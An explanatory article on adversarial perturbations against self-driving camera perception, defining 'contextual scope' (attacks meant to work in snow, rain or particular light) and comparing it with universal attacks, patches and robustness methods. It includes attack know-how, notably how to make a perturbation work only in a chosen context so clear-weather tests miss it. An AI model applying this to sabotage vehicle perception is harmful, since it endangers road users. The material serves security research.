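# Adversarial perturbations that target particular driving conditions: snow, rain, viewing angle and lighting

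## How can a small change to an image mislead a car's perception?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, chosen to cause a mistake. In driving, the input is usually a camera image, and the model is a neural network that finds vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lanes in it. The change may be too faint for a person to notice or as visible as a sticker on a stop sign. Perturbations also range from those that work on only one image to those that work on nearly any image. A contextual perturbation falls between these extremes. It is a single fixed change meant to work throughout a particular set of driving situations, such as snowy or rainy traffic.

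### What the camera models output

In a driving system, perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses a path through them, and control issues the steering and braking commands. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, stresses that each module relies on the output of the one before it. If perception detects an obstacle that isn't there, the car can therefore brake suddenly.

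Camera perception involves several tasks, and an attack takes a different form in each. Image classification gives one label to a whole image. A sign reader may do this by cropping the sign out of the camera frame, resizing the crop and outputting "stop" or "speed limit 45". Object detection gives a list of objects, each with a bounding box, a class label and a confidence score. An attacker can try to remove an object from the list, add a false one or change a label. Semantic segmentation gives a label to every pixel (road, pavement, vehicle), which helps a car work out where it can drive. Chi, Msahli and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that segmentation captures parts of the scene that boxes leave out, but takes much more computation.

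### The budget, and how an attacker spends it

A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the image is x and the perturbation is δ, the model receives x + δ. The size of δ must be limited, since otherwise an attacker could replace the whole picture. The usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single number in the list. The largest absolute entry of δ is called its L∞ norm, so the limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A common choice is ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale that ordinary images use. The L∞ norm is only a rough measure of what people notice, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) leaves better measures of perceived similarity to future work.

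Their paper also made the projected gradient attack a standard tool. Training a network means calculating how its loss, a measure of its error, would change with each of its internal weights, and then adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The attack turns this around. It keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. One step is

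xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here y is the correct answer, L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small step α. The projection Π then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range. The attack repeats this process.

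In a simple example, an image has two pixels, with values 0.60 and 0.41. A model computes the score 3 × (pixel 1) − 4 × (pixel 2) and outputs "pedestrian" if the score is above zero. Here ε is 0.03, close to 8/255, and α is 0.02. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second lowers the score.

| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| After the first step | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
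| After the second step, before projection | 0.56 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| After projection | 0.57 | 0.44 | −0.05 |

The pedestrian is gone, though neither pixel has moved by more than 0.03.

The two-pixel attack needed an image that was already close to the boundary. Real images have far more pixels, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by up to ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. Random noise of equal strength has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. With a million inputs and weights of equal size, the best perturbation shifts the output about a thousand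 times as much as typical random noise. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

Their experiments with handwritten digits fit this account. A network with ordinary training misread 89.4% of adversarial images. Adding random noise to the training images hardly helped (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise), whereas training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. A careful study therefore also tests a random or plain pattern of the same size and strength as a control.

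Mądry and his co-authors tested how well the projected gradient attack finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, found that attacks of this family with ε = 8/255 and 20 steps made almost all the segmentation models fail completely. Higher accuracy on clean images did not reliably bring more resistance.

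### What the attacker knows

All of this assumes a white-box setting, where the attacker has access to the inside of the model and so to its gradient. In a black-box setting, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker has to work with. A score-based attack uses the model's confidence values, which show whether a trial change is going in the right direction. A decision-based attack uses only the final label. A transfer attack builds the perturbation on a substitute model that the attacker controls, and relies on the target model making the same mistake.

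Attacks are generally weaker when the attacker knows less about the model. Mądry and his co-authors trained a network to resist attacks, using small photographs of everyday objects and animals. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. Transfer also depends on how similar the attacker's model is to the target. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that perturbations carry over poorly from older convolutional detectors to transformer-based ones. Transfer is the realistic case for cars on the market, since manufacturers do not publish their models.

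### Changing the image or changing the scene

A digital attack alters pixel values after the camera has recorded them. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that this requires breaking into the camera system. A physical attack changes something in front of the camera without altering the vehicle.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists several difficulties with physical attacks. A camera may not register a very faint change, printers reproduce colours inexactly, and the attacker can alter the sign but not the background behind it. The main difficulty is that distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches. The team therefore used visible black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. On a real stop sign, the stickers caused the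 intended misreading in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. These were white-box attacks on classifiers that the team had built itself. Classifying a sign is also easier than detecting one, which requires finding the sign first.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) took this further in *Adversarial Patch*. Their patch changes one region of the image with no limit per pixel, so the change is limited by the patch's area rather than by ε. The patch doesn't depend on the scene, much like a universal perturbation, which is a single change computed for nearly any image. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they inserted a picture of a real toaster, which worked much less well. They argue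 that a classifier must give one label to a picture of many things, so it learns to respond to the most conspicuous one, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

### Surviving a change of angle, distance or light

A perturbation computed for one exact image often stops working when the camera moves slightly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method they named expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, for instance random rotations, distances and brightness levels, and looks for the altered input x′ that maximises the average

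E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) ], with t drawn at random from T,

while the average visible difference between t(x′) and t(x) stays within a limit. At every step the computer draws new random transformations, works out the gradient through each of them, and moves along the average. A change that helps at one angle and hurts at another cancels out, and one that helps at most angles accumulates.

Researchers tested 1,000 altered images under 1,000 random transformations each, and on average the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%. They also 3D-printed a turtle coloured to look like a rifle to the classifier, which labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from various viewpoints.

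Robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The method also optimises only for the transformations in T, which the attacker chooses. Eykholt and his co-authors objected that computer-generated transformations can miss subtle physical effects, so they mixed in photographs of real signs at different distances and angles and in different light. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes expectation over transformation as the standard pipeline for physical attacks, but *AdvScene* (2026) still counts variation in viewpoint, lighting and distance among the central challenges.

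### Measuring whether an attack worked

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error, so it depends on which error was intended. The classifier labeled the printed turtle a rifle in 82% of photographs, some other wrong thing in 16%, and a turtle in 2%. The success rate is therefore 82% for a targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, and 98% for an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label. Errors that would occur without the attack should also be subtracted. In the test with 1,000 images, the classifier was right about 70.0% of the transformed but unperturbed images. The attack lowered that to 0.9%, so it accounts for about 69 percentage points of the 99% error rate.

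An attack that often succeeds against a model can also rarely work against a real car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although one attack worked every time against one function of certain cars. One likely reason for the low rate is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when detection is possible. If it had a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, it would hide the sign on only about 35% of approaches. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign is more likely to work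 when there are more such moments, because it needs to succeed only once.

Object detection needs a different measure, because one image holds many objects and a detector can miss real ones and report false ones. The usual measure is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting a box usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as this threshold varies, and mAP is its mean over all object classes. If a detector finds all four pedestrians in a test and reports nothing else, its average precision for pedestrians is 1. If an attack leaves it with one correct box and no false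 ones, the value falls to 0.25.

mAP measures how well the detector still works, so a high mAP under attack means a weak attack. This is easy to misread in a table where every other column reports success rates. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three detectors averaged 56.3% mAP on a standard set of photographs with a patch of random noise on the objects, 54.2% with a grey patch and 50.5% with a white one. The optimised patch lowered the average to 28.3%. That further drop of at least 22 points is due to optimisation rather than to merely covering part of the object. A white-box digital attack can do far more damage. The one in *Corrupting Attention* reduced a transformer detector from 42.1 to 0.97 mAP with ε = 8/255. Figures from different papers are not directly comparable, however, because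 the required overlap varies.

### The field in 2026

Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, published between 2019 and 2025, 41 manipulate the sensor's input, as all the attacks described here do. Few look at systems that combine cameras with radar or with LiDAR, which measures distance by laser, although many vehicles now use such combinations. Most of the studies ran their attacks on recorded data or in simulators, and only a minority tested them physically. Khan and colleagues also list the weather and light in each real-world test, but for more than a dozen studies they found none to list. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe the robustness of patches under diverse conditions as largely unexplored.

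## What does it mean for a perturbation to have contextual scope?

Researchers usually make a perturbation first and test later, if at all, which weather and lighting it works in. An attacker could also choose those conditions in advance. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues named this aim contextual scope in *The Attack Generator* (2019). The team, from neurocat and Volkswagen, wanted to break adversarial attacks into interchangeable parts so that researchers could assemble families of new attacks instead of publishing them one by one.

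### Scope among the attacker's goals

The taxonomy begins with a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and means of delivering a perturbation to the model. The goals cover three separate choices.

- **Specificity** is the kind of error the attacker wants. It may be any error at all, or one fixed output, such as an empty street whatever the camera sees. The attacker may also want the normal output with one class removed (all pedestrians, say), or with the objects of one class moved or resized.
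- **Imperceptibility** is the way in which the attack should escape notice. The change may be numerically small or merely unremarkable to a person. The false output may look plausible, or the attack may get past software built to detect it.
- **Scope** is the set of situations in which the perturbation should work.

A perturbation has contextual scope if it is fixed, image-agnostic (it does not depend on the particular image), and meant to cause label changes "for one or more specific contextual situations". This category falls between individual and universal scope. A perturbation with individual scope is made for one image, regardless of whether it works on others. A perturbation with universal scope is also fixed, but it changes the labels for a significant part of all the data, "with no explicit contextual dependencies".

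Assion and colleagues added the middle category. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), one of the taxonomies they set out to extend, had only individual and universal attacks. It listed 16 works as individual and one as universal.

An attacker can combine the three goals freely because they are separate. Four kinds of specificity, three scopes and four kinds of imperceptibility give 48 combinations before any mixing. One is a numerically small perturbation that removes pedestrians from the output in snowy traffic.

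### What selects the context, and what varies inside it

Assion and colleagues illustrate contextual scope with a perturbation that fools the model on snowy or rainy days under most angles, distances and lighting effects. Snow and rain are selecting conditions, which define the context. Angle, distance and lighting are tolerated variation, meaning the perturbation must still work as they change within that context.

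Any driving condition can be one that limits when a perturbation works or one that should make no difference. For example, an attacker might want an effect only when the sun is low, whatever the weather, or only when the camera sees a sign from far to one side.

| Context | Selecting condition | Tolerated variation |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy or rainy traffic | Snow or rain | Angle, distance, lighting |
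| Driving towards a low sun | Height and direction of the sun | Distance, traffic, snow on the ground |
| A sign seen from far to one side | Viewing angle | Weather, distance, time of day |

Much of the literature treats weather as a distortion that an attack must withstand, rather than as a condition that it targets. The survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) lists weather with distance, lighting and camera angle among the real-world distortions under which physical attacks have to keep working. The same condition can be both a target and a source of variation. An attack that targets night scenes, for example, still has to work under light from street lamps and headlights, which varies a great deal.

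Assion and colleagues blur the distinction when they classify existing attacks. The supplement to *The Attack Generator* assigns individual scope to four of five well-known methods, including the projected gradient attack. It labels the fifth, expectation over transformation, contextual because the method considers one image and relevant transformations of that image. Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. They wanted the turtle to fool the classifier from every viewpoint and had no particular weather or place in mind, so theSCOPE here consists of tolerated variation with hardly any selecting condition. A method that starts from one image also fits poorly in a category of image-agnostic perturbations. The label makes sense only if each transformed version counts as a separate image and the pictured object counts as the situation.

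### The scope measure

The mathematical version is clearer. Let F be the model, δ the perturbation and S the set of images x₁, …, x_N that represent the context. For each image the attacker specifies a desired output yᵢ*. The loss l(F(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ*) is low when the model, given the perturbed image, produces something close to that output. The scope measure is the average loss over S:

M(δ) = (1/N) Σᵢ l(F(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ*)

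Assion and colleagues then add a penalty on the size of the perturbation, which gives the full objective:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ l(F(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ*) + γ‖δ‖ₚ, with δ in A

The positive number γ sets the weight of the penalty on the perturbation's size. The subscript p specifies how size is measured, such as by the L∞ norm. A is the set of changes the attacker can make, which may cover the whole image or only a small area. Many published attacks replace the penalty with a fixed limit ε on size, which gives similar or identical solutions if γ is chosen well.

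Changing the scope means changing only S in the formula. If S contains one image, the perturbation has individual scope. If S is the model's whole training set, as in the universal attack on segmentation that Assion and colleagues started from, the attacker is aiming for universal scope. If S is a set of snowy photographs, the perturbation has contextual scope.

Suppose an attacker is choosing between two perturbations of equal size, A and B, with the following average losses. The numbers are invented, and lower is better for the attacker.

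| Images in S | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy only | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Clear only | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Half snowy, half clear | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The attacker would choose A for snow and B for a mixture, though the model and loss function are the same in both cases.

S also determines how much variation the perturbation tolerates after training. If nine-tenths of the snowy photographs are taken straight down the road, a perturbation can reach a low average loss and still fail at most other angles. It would then score well on the scope measure without meeting the verbal definition, which requires success at most angles. To represent the context properly, the attacker needs snowy images in which angle, distance and light vary about as much as they do on real roads.

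### Must the attack fail outside the context?

The objective contains no term for images outside S. Suppose the attacker finds a third perturbation, C, with an average loss of 0.2 in both snow and clear weather. C beats A on the snowy images, so the attacker picks C even though it also works in clear weather.

C satisfies the definition of contextual scope because it is fixed and image-agnostic and causes label changes in snow. Assion and colleagues state that the options within each part of their taxonomy are not necessarily mutually exclusive, so on their wording a universal perturbation that also works in snow has both scopes. A contextual perturbation therefore need not have explicit contextual dependencies, although one could infer that it should from the definition of universal scope, which rules them out.

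A stricter reading is possible, in which the perturbation must work inside the context and have little effect outside it. Such a perturbation is exclusive. *The Attack Generator* has no formula for this, but a second average is enough to express it:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ l(F(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ*) + β(1/M) Σⱼ l(F(zⱼ + δ), yⱼ) + γ‖δ‖ₚ, with δ in A

Here z₁, …, z_M are images from outside the context, yⱼ is the correct output for each, and β sets how much weight the attacker gives to preserving those outputs. In the invented example, suppose the second average is 0.2 for A, which barely harms performance on clear-weather images, and 1.9 for C. With β = 1, the two averages add up to 0.5 for A and 2.1 for C, so the attacker now prefers A.

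Experiments that select images by object class instead of weather suggest that the extra term matters in practice. In *CD-UAP* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues used a two-part loss much like the one above to train one perturbation that would make a classifier fail on chosen classes and leave the rest alone. For comparison, they also trained a perturbation only on images from 5 target classes out of 100. Accuracy fell by 63.2 percentage points on the target classes and by 53.7 points on the other 95, so leaving images out of S did very little to protect them. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) also reports that perturbations made for a single class attack other classes very effectively. If weather behaves like class, a perturbation computed only on snowy images will probably cause errors in sunshine too, but the analogy may not hold, because snow changes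 an image in different ways from a change of object.

An attacker who can alter the camera's digital images may not need exclusivity, because they could apply the perturbation when it snows and remove it afterwards. A printed pattern stays in place in all weather, so without exclusivity it could cause errors on every clear day and be noticed. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about classes, saying that a network quickly raises suspicion if it fails on everything. Exclusivity also matters to anyone testing a car, because a test in clear weather has a fair chance of exposing a perturbation like C but would probably miss one like A.

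### Light snow, a wet road and a single street

The phrase "snowy or rainy days" leaves a good deal open, and some cases are hard to place.

The definition doesn't specify how much snow makes a day snowy, so a day with a few falling flakes and a bare road is a borderline case. The weather report is a poor guide because the model receives only pixels, and on a snowy day the camera may show a ploughed street under a clear sky. A researcher could fix a threshold in advance, such as the share of the road surface that snow covers. Measuring the success rate at several levels of snow would be more informative, because it would show whether the effect stops abruptly or fades gradually. For an exclusive perturbation, it is best to leave the borderline images out of both averages and report them separately.

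"Rainy" can mean that rain is falling or that the ground is wet. These conditions often occur together, but they alter an image differently. Falling rain adds streaks and haze, while wet ground adds reflections that can remain after the rain stops. *Beyond Crash* (2026), which tests an attack on a simulated self-driving car, has separate settings for precipitation in the air, precipitation on the ground, cloudiness, and the height of the sun. With settings like these, a researcher can define S as "wet ground, whether or not rain is falling" or as "falling rain only".

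The context might also be one street. A fixed perturbation for that street meets the definition because it still has to work on many images, as traffic, light and camera position keep changing. Other writers would use different names for it. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) calls a patch attack by Nesti and colleagues "scene-specific". *UniAda* (2026), an attack on models that output steering and acceleration directly from camera images, calls a perturbation universal if it fools the model on almost all images from a distribution, which it represents with a driving record. By this standard, a perturbation for one street could be universal if the record came from that street. "Universal" and "contextual" are therefore well defined only once the researcher has stated the larger set of images that S belongs to.

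A very small S also creates a practical problem. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) warn in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that a perturbation can overfit the images used to compute it and then work less well on new ones. An attack that succeeds only on the images used to make it is little more than a collection of individual attacks that share one perturbation. Evidence of contextual scope therefore has to come from other images of the same context.

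In all three cases, the conditions an attacker targets can differ from those in which the attack works. The targeted conditions are the attack's scope. *AdvScene* uses the term "operational envelope" for the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed patch succeeds. The looser reading of contextual scope requires the envelope to cover most of the targeted context, and the exclusive reading also requires it to contain little else. *AdvScene* maps envelopes over the camera's orientation, position and lens settings, so its method can show whether a patch depends on angle or distance, but it would need to vary the weather too to show whether the patch depends on snow.

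A perturbation can have a narrow envelope by accident. The attack in *Beyond Crash* sometimes failed in heavy rain, when the camera could not see the patch clearly, so it depends somewhat on the weather even though nobody designed it to. The taxonomy defines scope by the attacker's goal, so this dependence does not give the attack contextual scope, even if a passenger would notice no difference between accidental and intended dependence.

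### Attacks called "context-aware"

The similar term "context-aware" has a different meaning in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021), where an object's context is the other objects around it. Detectors use the fact that some objects usually appear together, so a single false label may not fit the rest of the scene. The attack therefore changes several labels at once. To get a bird labeled as a table, it may also get a second bird labeled as a chair, or add a label for a chair that isn't there, because chairs often appear with tables. The team used a large collection of photographs to calculate how often objects occur together, and at what distances and relative sizes. On detectors that the attacker could not inspect, changing several labels had a success rate more than 10 percentage points higher, on average, than changing one label alone.

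Cai and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each image, so their attack has individual scope. The attack exploits context, whereas a perturbation with contextual scope is meant to work in a particular context.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, use "context-aware" to describe the model under attack. A context-aware network uses distant parts of the image to label each pixel. This improves accuracy, but it also lets a change to a building alter the labels of cars and pedestrians elsewhere. They found that the more accurate networks were more sensitive to such attacks, even with less than 1% of the image perturbed. This sensitivity isn't tied to a type of weather or light, so an attacker could in principle exploit it with a perturbation of any scope.

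### From the definition to later work

Assion and colleagues did not test contextual scope. They attacked a segmentation network they had trained themselves, using two new combinations of goals. One attack enlarged the pedestrians in the network's output. The other removed them by shifting pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. These attacks varied specificity and imperceptibility. For the sample results, S contained a single image (N = 1), which is individual scope. The paper shows that its building blocks can be exchanged, but offers no evidence that a perturbation for snowy or rainy traffic exists.

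The term does not seem to have caught on. Two later surveys, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) and *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), again list only individual and universal perturbations. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) include a category between the two, but they call it "class-universal" and define it by the object. Their example is one perturbation that works on every stop sign. In the taxonomy of Assion and colleagues, "every stop sign" could count as a context, and the perturbation would still have to work across changes in weather, angle and light. Khan and colleagues sort attackers' goals by effect, such as hiding an object or creating a false one. This corresponds to specificity and does not specify the conditions in which the attacker wants the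 effect to occur.

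## How does it differ from a universal perturbation?

The same optimisation can produce a universal or a contextual perturbation, and the two differ only in which images they are meant to fool. A context such as snow usually makes up a small part of the data, so a perturbation can succeed on most images and still fail completely in snow, or the other way round.

### One change for most photographs

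Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined a universal perturbation by two conditions:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and P( F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) ) ≥ 1 − η

The first condition limits the size of the perturbation δ. The second requires that δ change the label the model F gives to an image x, drawn at random from the data, with probability at least 1 − η. This probability is the fooling rate, and η is the largest share of images on which the perturbation may fail. The fooling rate compares the model's output on the perturbed image with its output on the original image, rather than with the correct label, so mistakes the model already makes do not inflate it.

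Their algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. If the current perturbation already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra change that would push the perturbed image across the nearest decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the model switches from one label to another. It adds this change to the perturbation. If the result exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the closest perturbation within the budget. A change that works for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes. It stops when the fooling rate on the sample images exceeds the target.

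The team computed perturbations for six image classifiers from 10,000 photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. With ε = 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, a change people barely notice, the fooling rates ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%. In a separate comparison that measured size as Euclidean length, the universal perturbation fooled one network on 85% of images, while random noise of the same length fooled it on only 10%. The perturbations also fooled classifiers they had not been computed for, at rates of 39% to 74%. Retraining on perturbed images gave limited protection. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the retrained network 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%, and after a second round the rate was 80.0%.

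### Street scenes

Segmentation is a harder target, because one fixed pattern has to control the labels of all the pixels at once, and each part of the pattern affects many of them. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* showed in 2017 that such patterns exist. Metzen and his co-authors computed the perturbation on 2,975 images from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 44 cities, and tested it on another 500.

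The first attack was meant to make the network output the same arbitrarily chosen street scene whatever the camera saw. With ε = 10, the network gave 91.0% of the pixels in the test images the label from that scene, and with ε = 2 it did so for 60.9%. An output that never changes would soon look odd in a moving car, so this attack suits a fixed camera better.

The second attack aimed to hide pedestrians without changing the rest of the output. Its target for each image was the network's normal output, with the pedestrians replaced by whatever was nearest to them. Because pedestrians cover few pixels, the attack mostly preserved the background when every pixel had equal weight. It hid 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the rest. With nearly all the weight on pedestrians, it hid 92% and preserved 86%. An attacker who wants an exclusive perturbation for snow would face the same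 trade-off when setting the weight β.

These perturbations worked nearly as well on a second collection of driving images, where they hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels. They transferred less completely to another network, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The fixed-scene perturbation still caused errors in the second network, cutting its IoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but they weren't the errors the attacker wanted, since the network's output matched the attacker's chosen scene with an IoU of only 9.5%.

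Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, explained why universal perturbations matter for cars. A camera running at 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds to compute an individual perturbation for each frame, while a universal one needs no further computation once it exists. They attacked a fast segmentation network using a method that needs no images and searches for a pattern that strongly activates every layer. The pattern removed cars and pedestrians from the output in four example scenes, which illustrate the attack but don't establish its success rate. Combining two ways of cleaning the image first restored much of the output. One averages similar pixels, and the other replaces small patches with the closest match from a library of clean patches.

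The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) calls attacks that use no images "data-independent". These attacks cannot target a context, because they have no image set S to restrict. Bär and his co-authors divided attacks only into individual and universal ones, although they cited *The Attack Generator* and one of them, Peter Schlicht of Volkswagen, co-wrote it.

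### Universal attacks in 2025 and 2026

Newer models are also vulnerable to universal perturbations. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) uses one perturbation across images, video frames and user prompts to attack SAM2, which segments whatever object a user marks in an image or video. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reduced the mean IoU of a related kind of model from 78.42% to 3.96% on images from the dataset used to compute the perturbation, and the same perturbation also lowered accuracy on other datasets. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) notes that the attacker needs access to the model's internals only while computing the perturbation. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) concentrated the perturbation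 in the background, away from the objects that the detector should find.

There is less evidence from driving. *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) described reliable transfer of a universal patch between different kinds of segmentation network as an unsolved problem and presented an attempt to solve it. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported that nobody had yet evaluated universal attacks on driving systems built on models that combine images with text.

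Wu, Chan and colleagues tested a universal perturbation on systems that detect road users and follow them from frame to frame in *Adversarial Tracking* (November 2026). They computed it on one map of a driving simulator and applied it across seven. It lowered tracking accuracy for both detectors they tried, though less than perturbations computed for individual frames did. One detector labelled many of its false detections as birds and the other labelled many as chairs, which vehicle-tracking systems often filter out. The team chose that map because its perturbation generalised best to the others, so a perturbation meant to be universal can evidently still depend on where its images come from.

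The perturbation in *UniAda* is universal only within a single driving scenario, such as a car stopping for a jaywalking pedestrian. It caused steering errors above 3.5° on 96.3% of images.

### What an overall success rate hides

None of these papers reports how a universal perturbation does in snow, and an overall success rate cannot fill the gap. Suppose a share p of the images belongs to the context S. If the perturbation succeeds at rate R_S inside the context and R_rest outside it, its overall rate is

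R = p · R_S + (1 − p) · R_rest

When p is small, R depends almost entirely on the images outside the context. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 images, 5% are snowy.

| Images fooled | Snowy (500) | Other (9,500) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual perturbation | 400 (80%) | 190 (2%) | 590 (5.9%) |
| Universal perturbation | 200 (40%) | 3,800 (40%) | 4,000 (40%) |

The contextual perturbation is twice as strong as the universal perturbation in snow, but its pooled rate is only 5.9%, below the 10% that random noise reached in the photograph experiment. Reporting only the pooled rate in the last column would therefore rank the two perturbations in the wrong order for snow.

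A high overall rate can be just as misleading. A universal perturbation may fail on a share η of all images, and in the worst case all those failures fall in the context. The failure rate there could then be as high as η/p, so the perturbation is guaranteed only a rate of

R_S ≥ 1 − η/p

If the right-hand side is negative, there is no guarantee. With η = 0.2 and p = 0.05, it is 1 − 4 = −3. The perturbation could fail on every snowy image, succeed on 84.2% of the others and still reach its overall rate of 80%. Even at 93.7%, the best rate in the 2016 experiments, a perturbation fails on 6.3% of images, which is more than the 5% that are snowy in this example. The overall rate would have to be 99.5% to guarantee 90% in snow.

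This is a worst case. If failures are unrelated to the weather, a perturbation that fools 80% of all images will also fool about 80% of snowy ones. The only way to find the fooling rate on snowy images is to count them separately.

### Is the best perturbation for snow always better in snow?

In principle, a perturbation chosen for snow cannot do worse there than a universal one of the same size. Take every perturbation within the budget and let δ_S be the one with the highest success rate on snowy images. Any universal perturbation δ_U within the same budget was also a candidate, so

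R_S(δ_S) ≥ R_S(δ_U)

The two perturbations are equally effective in snow if the universal one is already the best one for snow. The comparison is fair only if both may alter the same part of the image and the same errors count as successes for both. By the same argument, no contextual perturbation can beat the best universal one on the data as a whole.

The inequality does not cover exclusive perturbations, because they must also leave other images unaffected. This requirement rules out some candidates, possibly including the strongest ones for snow, so an exclusive perturbation may be weaker in snow than a universal one, even with perfect optimisation. The 80% in the example is an assumption and does not follow from the mathematics.

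One practical reason a perturbation computed for snow may work less well than a universal one is overfitting, which is more likely when snowy images are scarce. The Cityscapes perturbations had about 1.6 million adjustable values (1,024 × 512 pixels in three colours), which is enough to fit chance features of the sample. In the pedestrian attack, Metzen and his co-authors used between 100 and 1,700 images. However many they used, the perturbation hid nearly all the pedestrian pixels in those images, but it did better on new images when they had used more. Making the pattern repeat across the image, which leaves fewer values to adjust, also helped to hide pedestrians in new images, though it preserved the background less well.

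Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a perturbation computed from 500 photographs fooled one classifier on a little over 30% of new images, compared with 78.9% for one computed from 10,000. A collection of 10,000 driving images with 5% snow would contain only 500 snowy ones. If a universal perturbation computed from the whole collection works equally well in all weather, it could easily be more effective in snow than one computed from the snowy images alone. This comparison probably understates how well the snow-only perturbation would work, because the 500 photographs in the study had to represent 1,000 classes of object, whereas snowy streets have more in common with each other.

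The other reason is imperfect optimisation. The search can settle on a perturbation that is better than its near neighbours but far from the best overall. The 2016 algorithm stops once it reaches the target rate, without looking for the best perturbation, and its result depends on the order of the images. A poor run on snowy images can therefore produce a less effective perturbation than a good run on all images. A researcher comparing the two can reduce this risk by starting the snow-only search from the universal perturbation, then keeping whichever of the two works better on a separate set of snowy images.

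### Shared boundaries

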